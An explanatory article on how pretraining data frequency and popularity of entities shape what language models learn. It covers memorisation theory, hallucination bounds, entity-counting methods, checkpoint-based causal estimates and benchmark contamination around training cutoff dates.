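# What rare and popular entities reveal about what language models learn in pretraining

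## Two ways a model can come to know something

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most of what it can report about the world comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict a body of text called the pretraining corpus. The corpus can run to trillions of words, far more than anyone could read, so researchers have to work out indirectly which parts of it gave the model which knowledge.

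It is hard to tell how a model learned something, even in ordinary cases. A model that can recount the plot of a novel may have trained on the novel, on reviews of it, or possibly on neither. The answer matters to developers who want a model to lack some dangerous knowledge, because they must decide which documents to delete. Much of the evidence comes from comparing popular people, books and facts with rare ones, because people have written much more about the popular ones.

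### How pretraining works

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of 3.1 trillion tokens, or about 2.3 trillion words, so a token averages roughly three quarters of a word. About 3.7 billion of the corpus's 4.4 billion documents are web pages. The rest are social media posts, computer code, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and about 56,000 out-of-copyright books from the online library Project Gutenberg. The books make up only 0.2% of the tokens.

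The model then works through the corpus in steps. At every position in a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. The penalty at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. After each batch of passages, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) in the direction that lowers the total penalty. Pythia, a family of research models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), was trained for 143,000 steps with about 2.1 million tokens in each batch. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as a fact or records where it came from. Each document makes small changes to the parameters, which add to the changes from all the others.

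A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Comparing two checkpoints shows what the model gained or lost as it trained on the text between them. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model.

Researchers test what a model's parameters hold by asking closed-book questions, which come with no background text to consult. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking where the poet Dante was born, for which Florence is a correct answer. A stricter test, for verbatim memorisation, gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. Here, saying that a model "knows" something means only that it passes a test of this sort.

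### Direct exposure, secondary coverage and inference

*The Moonstone*, Wilkie Collins's 1868 detective novel, is about a diamond that disappears from an English country house on the night of a birthday party. A corpus may contain the novel's full text, pages that quote it, reviews, plot summaries, and many other detective novels. All of these could help a model answer a question about the book.

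Direct exposure is training on the text itself, or on a document that states the fact in question. Secondary coverage is training on documents about the text, person or subject that neither reproduce the text nor state the fact. The same document can be either, depending on what the model is later asked. A plot summary that names Sergeant Cuff as the detective is secondary coverage if the model is tested on Collins's prose. It is direct exposure for the closed-book question "Which sergeant investigates the theft?", and perhaps better than the novel, since it states the fact in one plain sentence. An essay on Collins's opium habit that mentions the book but not the detective is secondary coverage for both tests.

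Quotations make direct exposure and secondary coverage even harder to separate. A review that quotes two sentences of the novel is mostly secondary coverage, but it also exposes the model directly to those two sentences. A model can see a famous line thousands of times through quotations, while it sees the middle chapters only in full copies of the novel.

Counting relevant documents doesn't separate direct exposure to a fact from secondary coverage or noise. Kandpal and colleagues treated a document as relevant if it named both the main entity in the question and the entity in the answer (an entity is any nameable thing, such as a person, place or book). They checked one such document by hand for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% held related information.

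A model can also infer a right answer from related material, with neither kind of exposure. Someone who has read fifty country-house mysteries but nothing about *The Moonstone* might correctly guess that one of the house guests took the diamond. Many inferences are this easy. *E-BERT* (2019) points out that people with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian, so a right answer about such a person's language is weak evidence that the model knows about the person. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) lists facts that a model could predict even though they were absent from the training text, including that Hamidou Benmassoud's native language is French.

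A model can base a guess on popularity. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models to choose the larger of two countries by area. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country was mentioned more often in the training text. This works fairly well because mentions and land area correlate across countries (r = 0.62 on logarithmic scales). It fails for France and Brazil because France has about three times as many mentions, while Brazil has fifteen times the area.

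*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports a more impressive case of inference. Researchers took GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had finished pretraining, and trained it further only on distances and directions between unnamed places and known cities. One place appeared only as "City 50337", and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it. After this training, the model could identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing out any reasoning. However, it had about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, which is probably far denser evidence than the web offers on most things a developer might delete. The researchers also found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex patterns.

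Other experiments suggest tighter limits. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models on their biographies. The models answered about 97% of questions on single facts, such as one person's birthday or another's closest friend. They scored about 1% when asked for the birthday of someone's closest friend, unless pretraining had included combined statements about the same people. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on a similar two-step question, with the facts supplied in the prompt. The best scored about 50%, where chance was 33%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

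Both experiments used small models and did not allow written intermediate steps, which make such questions much easier. Most of the controlled studies also use small models, so their results are more likely to be distorted by guesses based on a name or on popularity than by inference across documents. For larger models, it would be rash to ignore such inference.

### Why popularity cannot separate them

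People write very often about only a few things. Under Zipf's law, an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, *f*(*r*) ≈ *C*/*r*, so the thousandth most common item appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. In the corpus that Chan and colleagues studied, China has 441 million mentions, while even a well-known country like Luxembourg has only 6.8 million. The long tail is the many entities, facts and texts that each appear only a few times. *KALA* (2022) reports that in one dataset of news questions, more than 20,000 of about 60,000 entities appear exactly once, while the broadcaster CNN appears about 20,000 times.

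Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition of the long tail in the literature, so where it begins is a matter of choice. Some studies judge rarity by how often an entity appears in a public database such as Wikidata rather than in a training corpus. This is a poor substitute. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between entity counts in Wikidata and in Dolma, a training corpus.

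Even with exact counts, it is hard to tell whether a model learned about a novel from its text or from other writing about it. A popular novel has many copies of its text in circulation and also many quotations, reviews and summaries, while an obscure one tends to have none of these. Models answer better when more documents bear on a question, but we would expect that whether they learned from the texts, from writing about them, or from both.

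Statisticians call this problem confounding. A confounder is a factor that varies along with the suspected cause and could explain the result. Suppose children who borrow many library books read better than children who borrow few. The books may help, but keen readers also borrow more, so keenness is a confounder. Now suppose a burst pipe closes the library in one of two similar towns for a year. If reading scores slip in that town and hold steady in the other, keenness is unlikely to explain the difference, because the burst pipe had nothing to do with how much the children like reading. This is a natural experiment, a comparison that uses variation the researcher did not create but that is as good as random for the question asked.

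For novels, direct exposure and secondary coverage confound each other. Dolma shows how they can come apart. It includes Project Gutenberg's old books, and Soldaini and colleagues deliberately left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of copyright lawsuits. In a corpus with that policy, one would expect to find novels of all four kinds:

| | Secondary coverage high | Secondary coverage low |
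|---|---|---|
| **Direct exposure high** | *The Moonstone*: free full text, frequent quotation, plenty of reviews and study guides | A forgotten Victorian novel: full text on Project Gutenberg, almost no discussion |
| **Direct exposure low** | A recent bestseller under copyright: reviews and summaries everywhere, little of the text beyond quotations | An out-of-print novel under copyright: no digital copy, a few catalogue entries |

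*The Moonstone* and the out-of-print novel differ in both respects, so a gap between a model's scores on them could come from either difference or both. The forgotten Victorian novel and the bestseller help separate the two. If a model answers plot questions about the bestseller nearly as well as questions about *The Moonstone*, it doesn't need the full text to answer them. If it can continue long passages of the forgotten novel word for word, it can do so without having seen reviews.

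The table simplifies both cases. A web crawl may include pirated copies of the bestseller. The forgotten novel may appear only once in the training data while *The Moonstone* appears in dozens of editions, yet the table would label both "high". The bestseller also differs from the Victorian novel in age and style, which could make its plot easier or harder to learn. Still, there are real candidates for these cells. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books, and the developers of one of those models say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books.

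### Why open models matter

Placing a novel in the table requires access to the training corpus, and the developers of the leading commercial models keep theirs private. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) had to rely on public statements, court cases and earlier extraction results to judge which books such models had probably trained on. Many other developers publish a model's parameters but not its training data. Outsiders can query these open-weight models as much as they like, but they cannot count what was in the data. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced a model trained on Dolma, describes this lack of access as an obstacle to studying how data shapes what models can do.

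Fully open projects removed the obstacle for part of the field. Pythia's 16 models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained half of them on the Pile, a public English corpus, and half on a copy without near-duplicates, with the data in the same order for all models. They also published a tool that reconstructs each training batch, so researchers can find the step at which a model was trained on a passage and examine the checkpoints before and after it.

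The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, has done the same on a larger scale with its OLMo models and the Dolma corpora. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and checkpoints from every stage of training for models of up to 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) followed in October 2026, with all its training datasets open to download, and on 30 November 2026 Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small models with 1,707 checkpoints.

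A corpus can be hard to search even when it is available. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "Buffalo" or just "the team". To address this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled such mentions throughout English Wikipedia, for more than 7 million entities, and trained 12 models on the labelled text. A corpus can also be too large to analyse in full. When two researchers at Georgia Tech tried to trace Olmo 3's social reasoning to kinds of training text, they could analyse only about 5.7 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion documents, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*.

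Researchers have used this access to answer different questions. Counting the relevant documents in a corpus can show whether accuracy varies with their number, but not why. Researchers can also use the point at which a passage appears in training as a natural experiment to test whether training on it caused the model to memorise it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used Pythia's public data and checkpoints to estimate such effects. Studies of books test whether a model knows a book's text or what people have written about it.

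Experiments reveal more because the researcher chooses what the model trains on. Retraining without certain documents shows whether the model needed them. Adding invented texts and facts shows how much exposure a model needs to learn them, and how many indirect exposures have the same effect as one direct exposure. Skills such as arithmetic need different experiments because no single document states a skill. Filtering a whole subject out of the corpus shows what a model can still learn about it from everything else. This design is the closest of these to the problem facing a developer who wants to keep a model from learning a dangerous capability.

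## How accuracy rises with frequency

Language models answer questions more accurately when the subject appears often in their training text. Theorists have given reasons to expect some of this effect even if the training text contains no errors.

### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) set out to explain why the best classifiers, programs that learn to label examples, fit their training data almost perfectly, including mislabelled and very unusual examples that seem useless for anything else. In traditional theory, this is a fault, because memorising noise should make a program do worse on new examples.

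Feldman's explanation starts from the long tail of rare cases in the data. Photographs labelled "bird" show many species from many angles, and most of these combinations are rare. In a training set of *n* photographs, some combinations appear exactly once. Memorising that one example improves accuracy if the combination makes up about 1/*n* of all photographs, because it will probably come up again, but gains almost nothing if the combination is far rarer. With only one example, a program can't tell which case it has, so skipping the useless examples would mean skipping useful ones too, and it has to memorise them all to be as accurate as possible.

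Feldman defines memorisation in a way that an experimenter could measure. For a training example *i*,

mem(*i*) = Pr[right on *i* after training on everything] − Pr[right on *i* after training on everything except *i*].

A value near 1 means the model gets the example right only because it trained on that example. A value near 0 means the rest of the data would have taught the model the answer anyway.

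He also worked out the cost of not memorising. The error rate exceeds the best achievable one by at least τ₁ for each once-seen example that the program gets wrong, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is an item's true frequency. In words, τ₁ is the average true frequency of the items that happened to appear once. With 50,000 items that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, a program that fails to fit those examples adds about 7 percentage points to an error rate that is already about 15% at best.

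This theory is about labels rather than sentences, and it applies only where the label is unpredictable from the rest of the data. Birthplaces and birthdays meet that condition fairly well.

### How many errors to expect

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) estimate how often a model will state falsehoods. They distinguish systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, from arbitrary ones, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can work out systematic facts from a rule, but it can only guess at an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training text.

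They estimate how many such facts are missing by using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different town councillor's. Two of the ten statements are about people mentioned only once, so we would expect about 20% of further statements from the same source to be about people not yet mentioned. Now suppose a model produces birthday statements in the same proportions as its source. About 20% of them will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It will get about one in 365 of those right, so nearly 20% of all its statements will be false.

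Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, of course. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version for questions and answers that includes the correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *sr* is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*, and |*E*| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain, and a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the training text in a similar sense. With 100 million birthday statements and *sr* = 20%, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, minus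 δ.

This argument predicts errors about facts missing from the corpus, so even a model that had perfectly memorised every birthday in its corpus would make them. The facts seen once only help to estimate how many facts are missing. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it then stops matching the statistics of its training text, which is what pretraining optimises. The argument does not explain errors about facts that the corpus repeats. As Kalai and Vempala note, most published papers appear in several places online, so invented references need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity.

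*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship empirically. Effect sizes varied so much between models and datasets that the researchers relied only on the direction of the effects.

### Counting relevant documents

Neither theory says how many times a real model must meet a fact before it can answer a question about it. Kandpal and colleagues approached this with frequency-performance curves, which plot a model's accuracy against the number of relevant training documents, usually on a logarithmic scale. Their method had five steps:

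1. They ran entity-linking software, which matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text from five corpora. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores and gave them a list of the documents that mention each entity.
2. They ran the same software on questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question they picked out one answer entity. If the question named several entities, they chose the one that appears most often alongside the answer.
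3. They counted the documents that contain both entities, which is called co-occurrence. They discarded any question with a count of zero, on the grounds that the software had probably made a mistake.
4. They showed each model four sample questions with answers, asked the test question with no background text, and accepted only an exact match.
5. They grouped the questions by count (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and averaged the accuracy in each group, leaving out groups of fewer than 500 questions.

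Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents for every model tested. The largest was BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. It answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000, an average gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) later found a similar relationship across languages in OLMo, starting early in pretraining. Other researchers have reported frequency effects in arithmetic.

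In one of several checks on this result, Kandpal and colleagues judged about 60% of a sample of the counted documents to be at least somewhat relevant. If irrelevant documents make up about the same share of the count for rare questions as for popular ones, they would mostly blur the curve rather than create it. The overall figure doesn't show whether that is true, and I expect the share to be larger for popular pairs of names, which can appear together for many reasons.

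The number of documents that mention only the question entity correlates with accuracy overall, as does the number that mention only the answer entity. But neither count correlates with accuracy among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. These simpler counts seem to correlate with accuracy mainly because famous names also appear together more often.

Another worry is that questions about rare things are simply harder. To test this, the researchers measured how often human annotators agreed on the answers to Natural Questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. However, the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their results suggest that the rare questions are clear and easy to look up, not necessarily that they are easy to learn from a corpus. The researchers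 also tested cause and effect more directly by retraining a model without some of the relevant documents.

### Page views as a substitute for counts

Counting an entity's mentions requires a public corpus and a lot of computing. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead measured popularity by the monthly page views of the entity's Wikipedia article. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by putting facts from the Wikidata database into standard wordings. The questions cover 16 types of relationship, such as who directed a film or which country a place is in.

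In tests of ten models, accuracy generally rose with page views. The correlation between popularity and a right answer was about 0.4 for the strongest model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and about 0.1 for one of the smallest.

How much accuracy rose with popularity depended on the kind of question. It rose clearly for film directors. For countries it was high throughout and showed no trend, probably because models can guess a country from how a name looks. They can also guess a common answer, such as "red" when asked for a colour. Where guessing works this well, a flat curve is weak evidence of how many of the rare facts a model has learned.

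In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested how closely Wikipedia page views match how often entities appear in the training data of two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of that data, counted each entity's name and unambiguous aliases, and compared the counts with page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024. The 2,000 entities were people, places, organisations, works of art and products. For each type, they took the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest from a larger random sample.

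Across all the entities, the rank correlation between counts and page views averaged 0.76. It was 0.41 within the popular group and only 0.10 within the rare group. The high overall figure partly reflects the design, since comparing two extremes and leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation. Page views can distinguish popular entities from rare ones, but they are nearly useless for ranking the rare ones by count, so studies that use them to compare very rare entities mostly measure noise.

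Mozafari and colleagues also asked the models which of two entities was more popular. The resulting rankings correlated with exposure counts at an average of 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one. In the rare group the correlations were 0.28 and 0.31, which are low but higher than those for page views. The researchers conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than page views. That is plausible, but they report only correlations with exposure. A direct test would also need the correlation between the models' judgements and page views. Popularity judgements also don't show whether a model knows facts about an entity, such as where a person was born.

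Page views seem good enough for broad comparisons. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that each of 22 models assigns to an entity's name and found an average rank correlation of 0.70.

### Better ways of counting

Gottesman and colleagues got better counts by using hyperlinks, entity-linking software and a program that works out which words refer to the same thing to label a copy of Wikipedia. At least 97% of the passages their method retrieved were about the entity in question. For a search that matched any of an entity's known aliases, ignoring capital letters, that share fell to 27% as the search returned more passages.

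The researchers then tested a model with 1 billion parameters on PopQA. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views or a count of either entity alone. But frequency still left a lot unexplained. The model learned some facts that appeared no more than ten times in its training data and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. Among the most frequent facts, those it got right had more often appeared with both entities named explicitly. Explicit statements may teach a model more, but the researchers didn't rewrite any passages to test this.

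A count of co-occurrences also ignores how common each name is by itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, suggest that the location of NVIDIA's headquarters is easier to learn than that of Apple's, because the word "Apple" appears in so many other contexts. Their measure starts with *P*(*s*), *P*(*o*) and *P*(*s*,*o*), the shares of documents that contain the subject, the answer and both. They calculate

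*I*(*s*,*o*) = *P*(*s*,*o*) × log₂[*P*(*s*,*o*) / (*P*(*s*)*P*(*o*))].

The fraction in brackets equals 1 if the two names appear together only as often as chance would produce, and it grows as they appear together more often than that. The researchers take the logarithm of *I* and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives a score they call MI, for mutual information. Finally, they adjust for the number of parameters, Φ, to get size-dependent mutual information:

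SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂Φ).

They tested 24 models on about 12,700 facts. For Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, the plain co-occurrence count explained 60% of the variation in accuracy, MI explained 85.3%, and SMI explained 85.6%. Nearly all the improvement comes from allowing for how common the names are. The adjustment for model size adds little because its exponent barely changes, from 1.042 for a model with 14 million parameters to 1.027 for one with 176 billion.

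Those percentages are averages over groups of facts with similar scores. Predictions for single facts were much worse, with a typical error of about 27 percentage points for the same Pythia model. Jiang and colleagues list cases where co-occurrence alone predicted accuracy badly. Paris and Europe appear together in 3.8 million paragraphs, yet a model completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe" only 4% of the time, presumably because "France" is the more natural answer. The Hungarian sports club Csepel SC and its home city, Budapest, appear together in only 172 paragraphs, but accuracy was 66%. Csepel is a district of Budapest, so a model could guess the city from the club's name.

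Models can also differ in how much they learn from the same text. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of four different designs on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. To summarise each model's results, they fitted the curve

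*F*(*x*) = 1 − [*L*₀ + *x*₀/(1 + *x*)^α],

where *F* is the probability of a right answer and *x* is the number of sentences. *L*₀ is an error rate that no amount of exposure removes, *x*₀ sets the starting point, and α is how fast a model learns from additional sentences. Their best estimates were *L*₀ = 0 and *x*₀ = 0.88 for all the models. The best model, a Llama design with 360 million parameters, had an α of 0.12. For that model the curve gives 12% accuracy at zero sentences, 34% at ten and 49% at a hundred.

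The models differed mostly on the rarer facts. On facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences, accuracy ranged from 26% to 33%, and the Llama designs beat the others of similar size. On facts that appeared in more sentences, every model scored between 79% and 89%, and the larger models had no clear advantage.

### Whether larger models learn rarer facts

In 2022 it seemed that no practical increase in size would let models learn rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size and got a nearly straight line. They extended the line to estimate how large a model would need to be to match people or a strong specialised system. They give the size as a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters in their introduction, but as more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) in their analysis.

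This estimate is now of historical interest. The estimated model size is thousands to millions of times that of the largest model in the data, and the estimate assumes that developers would change only size. It also compares models answering from memory with people who had the text in front of them.

Other studies disagree about whether larger models do better on rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, Mallen and colleagues found that a 20-billion-parameter model scored 16% and the much larger GPT-3 only 19%. Gottesman and colleagues likewise found that model size helped with facts whose entities appeared together in at least 100 passages, but made little difference below that. Christoph and colleagues, however, found that larger models did better on the rarer facts but not on the most frequent ones.

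The two studies may disagree partly because they define rarity differently. A fact with 500 supporting sentences is in the rarer group for Christoph and colleagues but would be frequent by Gottesman and colleagues' standard. Christoph and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than open ones, so even small models got most of the frequent facts right and had little room to improve. I suspect that larger models improve first on common facts and then on progressively rarer ones, so each study found gains where its models could still improve.

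### Rare facts in recent models

Recent models appear to store far more rare facts than those early results suggested, but they can't always retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if it was right more than half the time on either task. To count as known, the model had to pass four questions without that text, two of them reversed. (For example, one might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and its reverse where Oasis played their first gig.)

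By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to retrieve 25–33% of them. The best models had stored popular and rare facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, while the gap in retrieval often exceeded 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't retrieve directly.

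Storage and retrieval differ partly because of how they are defined, since passing one of two tests with a long hint is easier than passing all four without one. A hint might also let a model guess the answer, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts. But the same definitions apply to popular and rare facts, so they don't easily explain why the gap between the two is so much wider for retrieval than for storage. If this is right, a frequency-performance curve for a recent model partly measures how easily it can retrieve what it has stored. A model that answers wrongly after a developer has deleted documents on a dangerous subject may therefore still have the knowledge stored.

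These are still facts from Wikipedia, which leaves out much of the long tail. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models on 600 randomly chosen entities, grouped by how many statements Wikidata holds about each. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the reference facts for the group with the fewest statements and 39% for the group with the most. The share of its statements that were correct barely changed, from 76% to 79%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both measures rose, from 26% to 36% of the reference facts and from 51% to 63% of its statements correct. So GPT-5.4 mostly covered less about obscure entities, while DeepSeek V3.2 was also wrong more often. These groups are rough, though, because Wikidata is a poor guide to how rare an entity is in a training corpus.

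Most tests cannot detect that difference, because they give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under such rules, a model should always guess. They propose telling the model, for instance, to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. A guess made with exactly 90% confidence would then score zero on average.

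*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that measures guessing. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, which made it more reliable than similarly accurate models such as gpt-oss-120b.

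Models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they guess. The questions are difficult, but nobody outside the companies that trained these models can count how often the answers appear in the training data. The figures do show that willingness to guess can affect a curve of accuracy against frequency. If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses more will score higher on questions about rare entities when the answers are easy to guess.

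### Two kinds of exposure in one count

Better counting doesn't separate direct exposure from secondary coverage, because documents of both kinds go into the same count. The count excludes documents that mention only one of the two entities, but popular entities tend to have more of those too.

If a model can learn Dante's birthplace only from documents that state it, accuracy will rise with the number of documents that mention him, because more mentions usually mean more documents that state his birthplace. Accuracy will also rise if essays on his exile and politics help too, by linking him to Florence without saying that he was born there. The curve could have exactly the same shape in both cases.

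Facts that are common in one corpus are usually common in others, so comparing corpora doesn't help much. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

If general writing about an entity taught a model facts that the writing doesn't state, then among questions with fewer than five co-occurrences, the model should do better on the entities that people write about more. Kandpal and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and single-entity counts among these questions. This is the best clue in their data and some evidence against a large effect of secondary coverage on simple facts, but it comes from a small and noisy part of it. They had also excluded the questions with no co-occurrences, where the model could have learned the answer only from secondary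 coverage.

Christoph and colleagues allowed for facts with no matching sentences, and their curve starts at 12% accuracy for those facts. They suggest that their search may have missed some sentences, or that the models learned from related facts or made educated guesses. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

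## Accidents of timing and order

Counting the documents that mention a subject cannot separate the effect of exposure from the effects of everything else that makes the subject popular, but accidents of timing and order sometimes can. Shuffling determines whether a passage comes early or late in a training run, and the developer's cutoff date for training data determines whether a programming puzzle gets into the corpus. Neither has much to do with how famous the item is. Comparing early items with late ones, or items from before the cutoff with items from after it, can therefore show what exposure did, provided the two groups are otherwise alike. That assumption is much more plausible in some cases than in others.

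### Before and after a batch

Feldman defines memorisation by comparing a model trained on an example with one trained on the same data without it. Retraining a large model for each example would take too much compute. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses the order of the Pythia models' training data to estimate the same kind of effect without retraining.

When a model trains on a group of passages between two checkpoints, we can score it by the average log probability it gives to a whole passage. This score is negative and rises towards zero as the model's predictions improve. We want to know how much higher the score is after training than it would have been if the model had skipped the group. We can't observe what the score would have been, because the model did train on the group.

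One substitute is the score on held-out passages, which come from the same source but which the developers kept out of training. This is fair only if the two sets are equally easy to predict. Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, needs less. It makes two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on the group, the model's score on it would have changed by as much as its score on the held-out passages did.
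- **No anticipation.** Training on the group has no effect before it happens.

Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the scores on the trained group before and after, and *H*₀ and *H*₁ the scores on the held-out passages at the same two checkpoints. With no anticipation, *T*₀ is a clean starting point. With parallel trends, the score without training would have been *T*₀ + (*H*₁ − *H*₀). Subtracting this from *T*₁ gives

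effect = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*H*₁ − *H*₀).

Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group | −5,020 | −4,950 | +70 |
| Held-out passages | −5,000 | −4,960 | +40 |

The model improved by 40 on text it was not trained on, because it was getting better at English in general. The other 30 of the trained group's improvement is the effect of training on that group. Comparing only the two "after" scores would give 10, which is too low because the trained group happened to start out harder. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, a gain of 30 makes each token about 1.5% more probable on average.

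The researchers applied this method to eight Pythia models. They sampled 100 passages from every thousand batches, plus 2,000 held-out passages. Larger models memorised more and kept it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting effect. In the models that retained something, the effect levelled off after about 25,000 further steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups of passages had no statistically significant effect left, and the groups seen most recently had the strongest.

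The researchers think this recency effect comes from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The rate is high for much of the run, so new text overwrites old, but low near the end. They suggest that developers put text early in training if they need to train on it but don't want the model to memorise it. Biderman and colleagues had found that order made no difference to memorisation, but they measured it differently.

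The parallel trends assumption is easy to believe here because the order was random. The same shuffle scatters reviews and discussions of the passages throughout the run. On average, these help the model as much with held-out passages as with trained ones, so the subtraction removes their effect. The design is therefore unusually good at isolating the effect of direct exposure. However, it averages over groups of mostly unremarkable passages, so it doesn't show whether the effect differs for famous texts. It also measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it answers questions about it. Researchers can get finer control by choosing texts and inserting them at random.

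### Before and after a cut-off date

Few commercial developers release checkpoints or training data, but many state a cut-off date for the data. In March 2023 the researcher Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved all ten of the easy pre-2021 problems he took from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, but none of ten recent easy ones. GPT-4's stated cut-off was September 2021.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, studied this observation systematically. They had models write programs for about 8,000 Codeforces problems published between 2010 and 2023, and measured each problem's popularity by counting how often its name or number appeared on GitHub. They then estimated how the odds of passing a test (passes divided by failures) rose with the logarithm of that count, controlling for how difficult people found the problem.

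An earlier version of the paper, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), gives these estimates of the change in odds for each unit of the logarithm, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Problems before the cut-off | Problems after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +4.5% (3.9 to 5.1) | 0.0% (−1.4 to 1.4) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.5% (1.9 to 3.1) | +1.4% (−0.2 to 3.0) |

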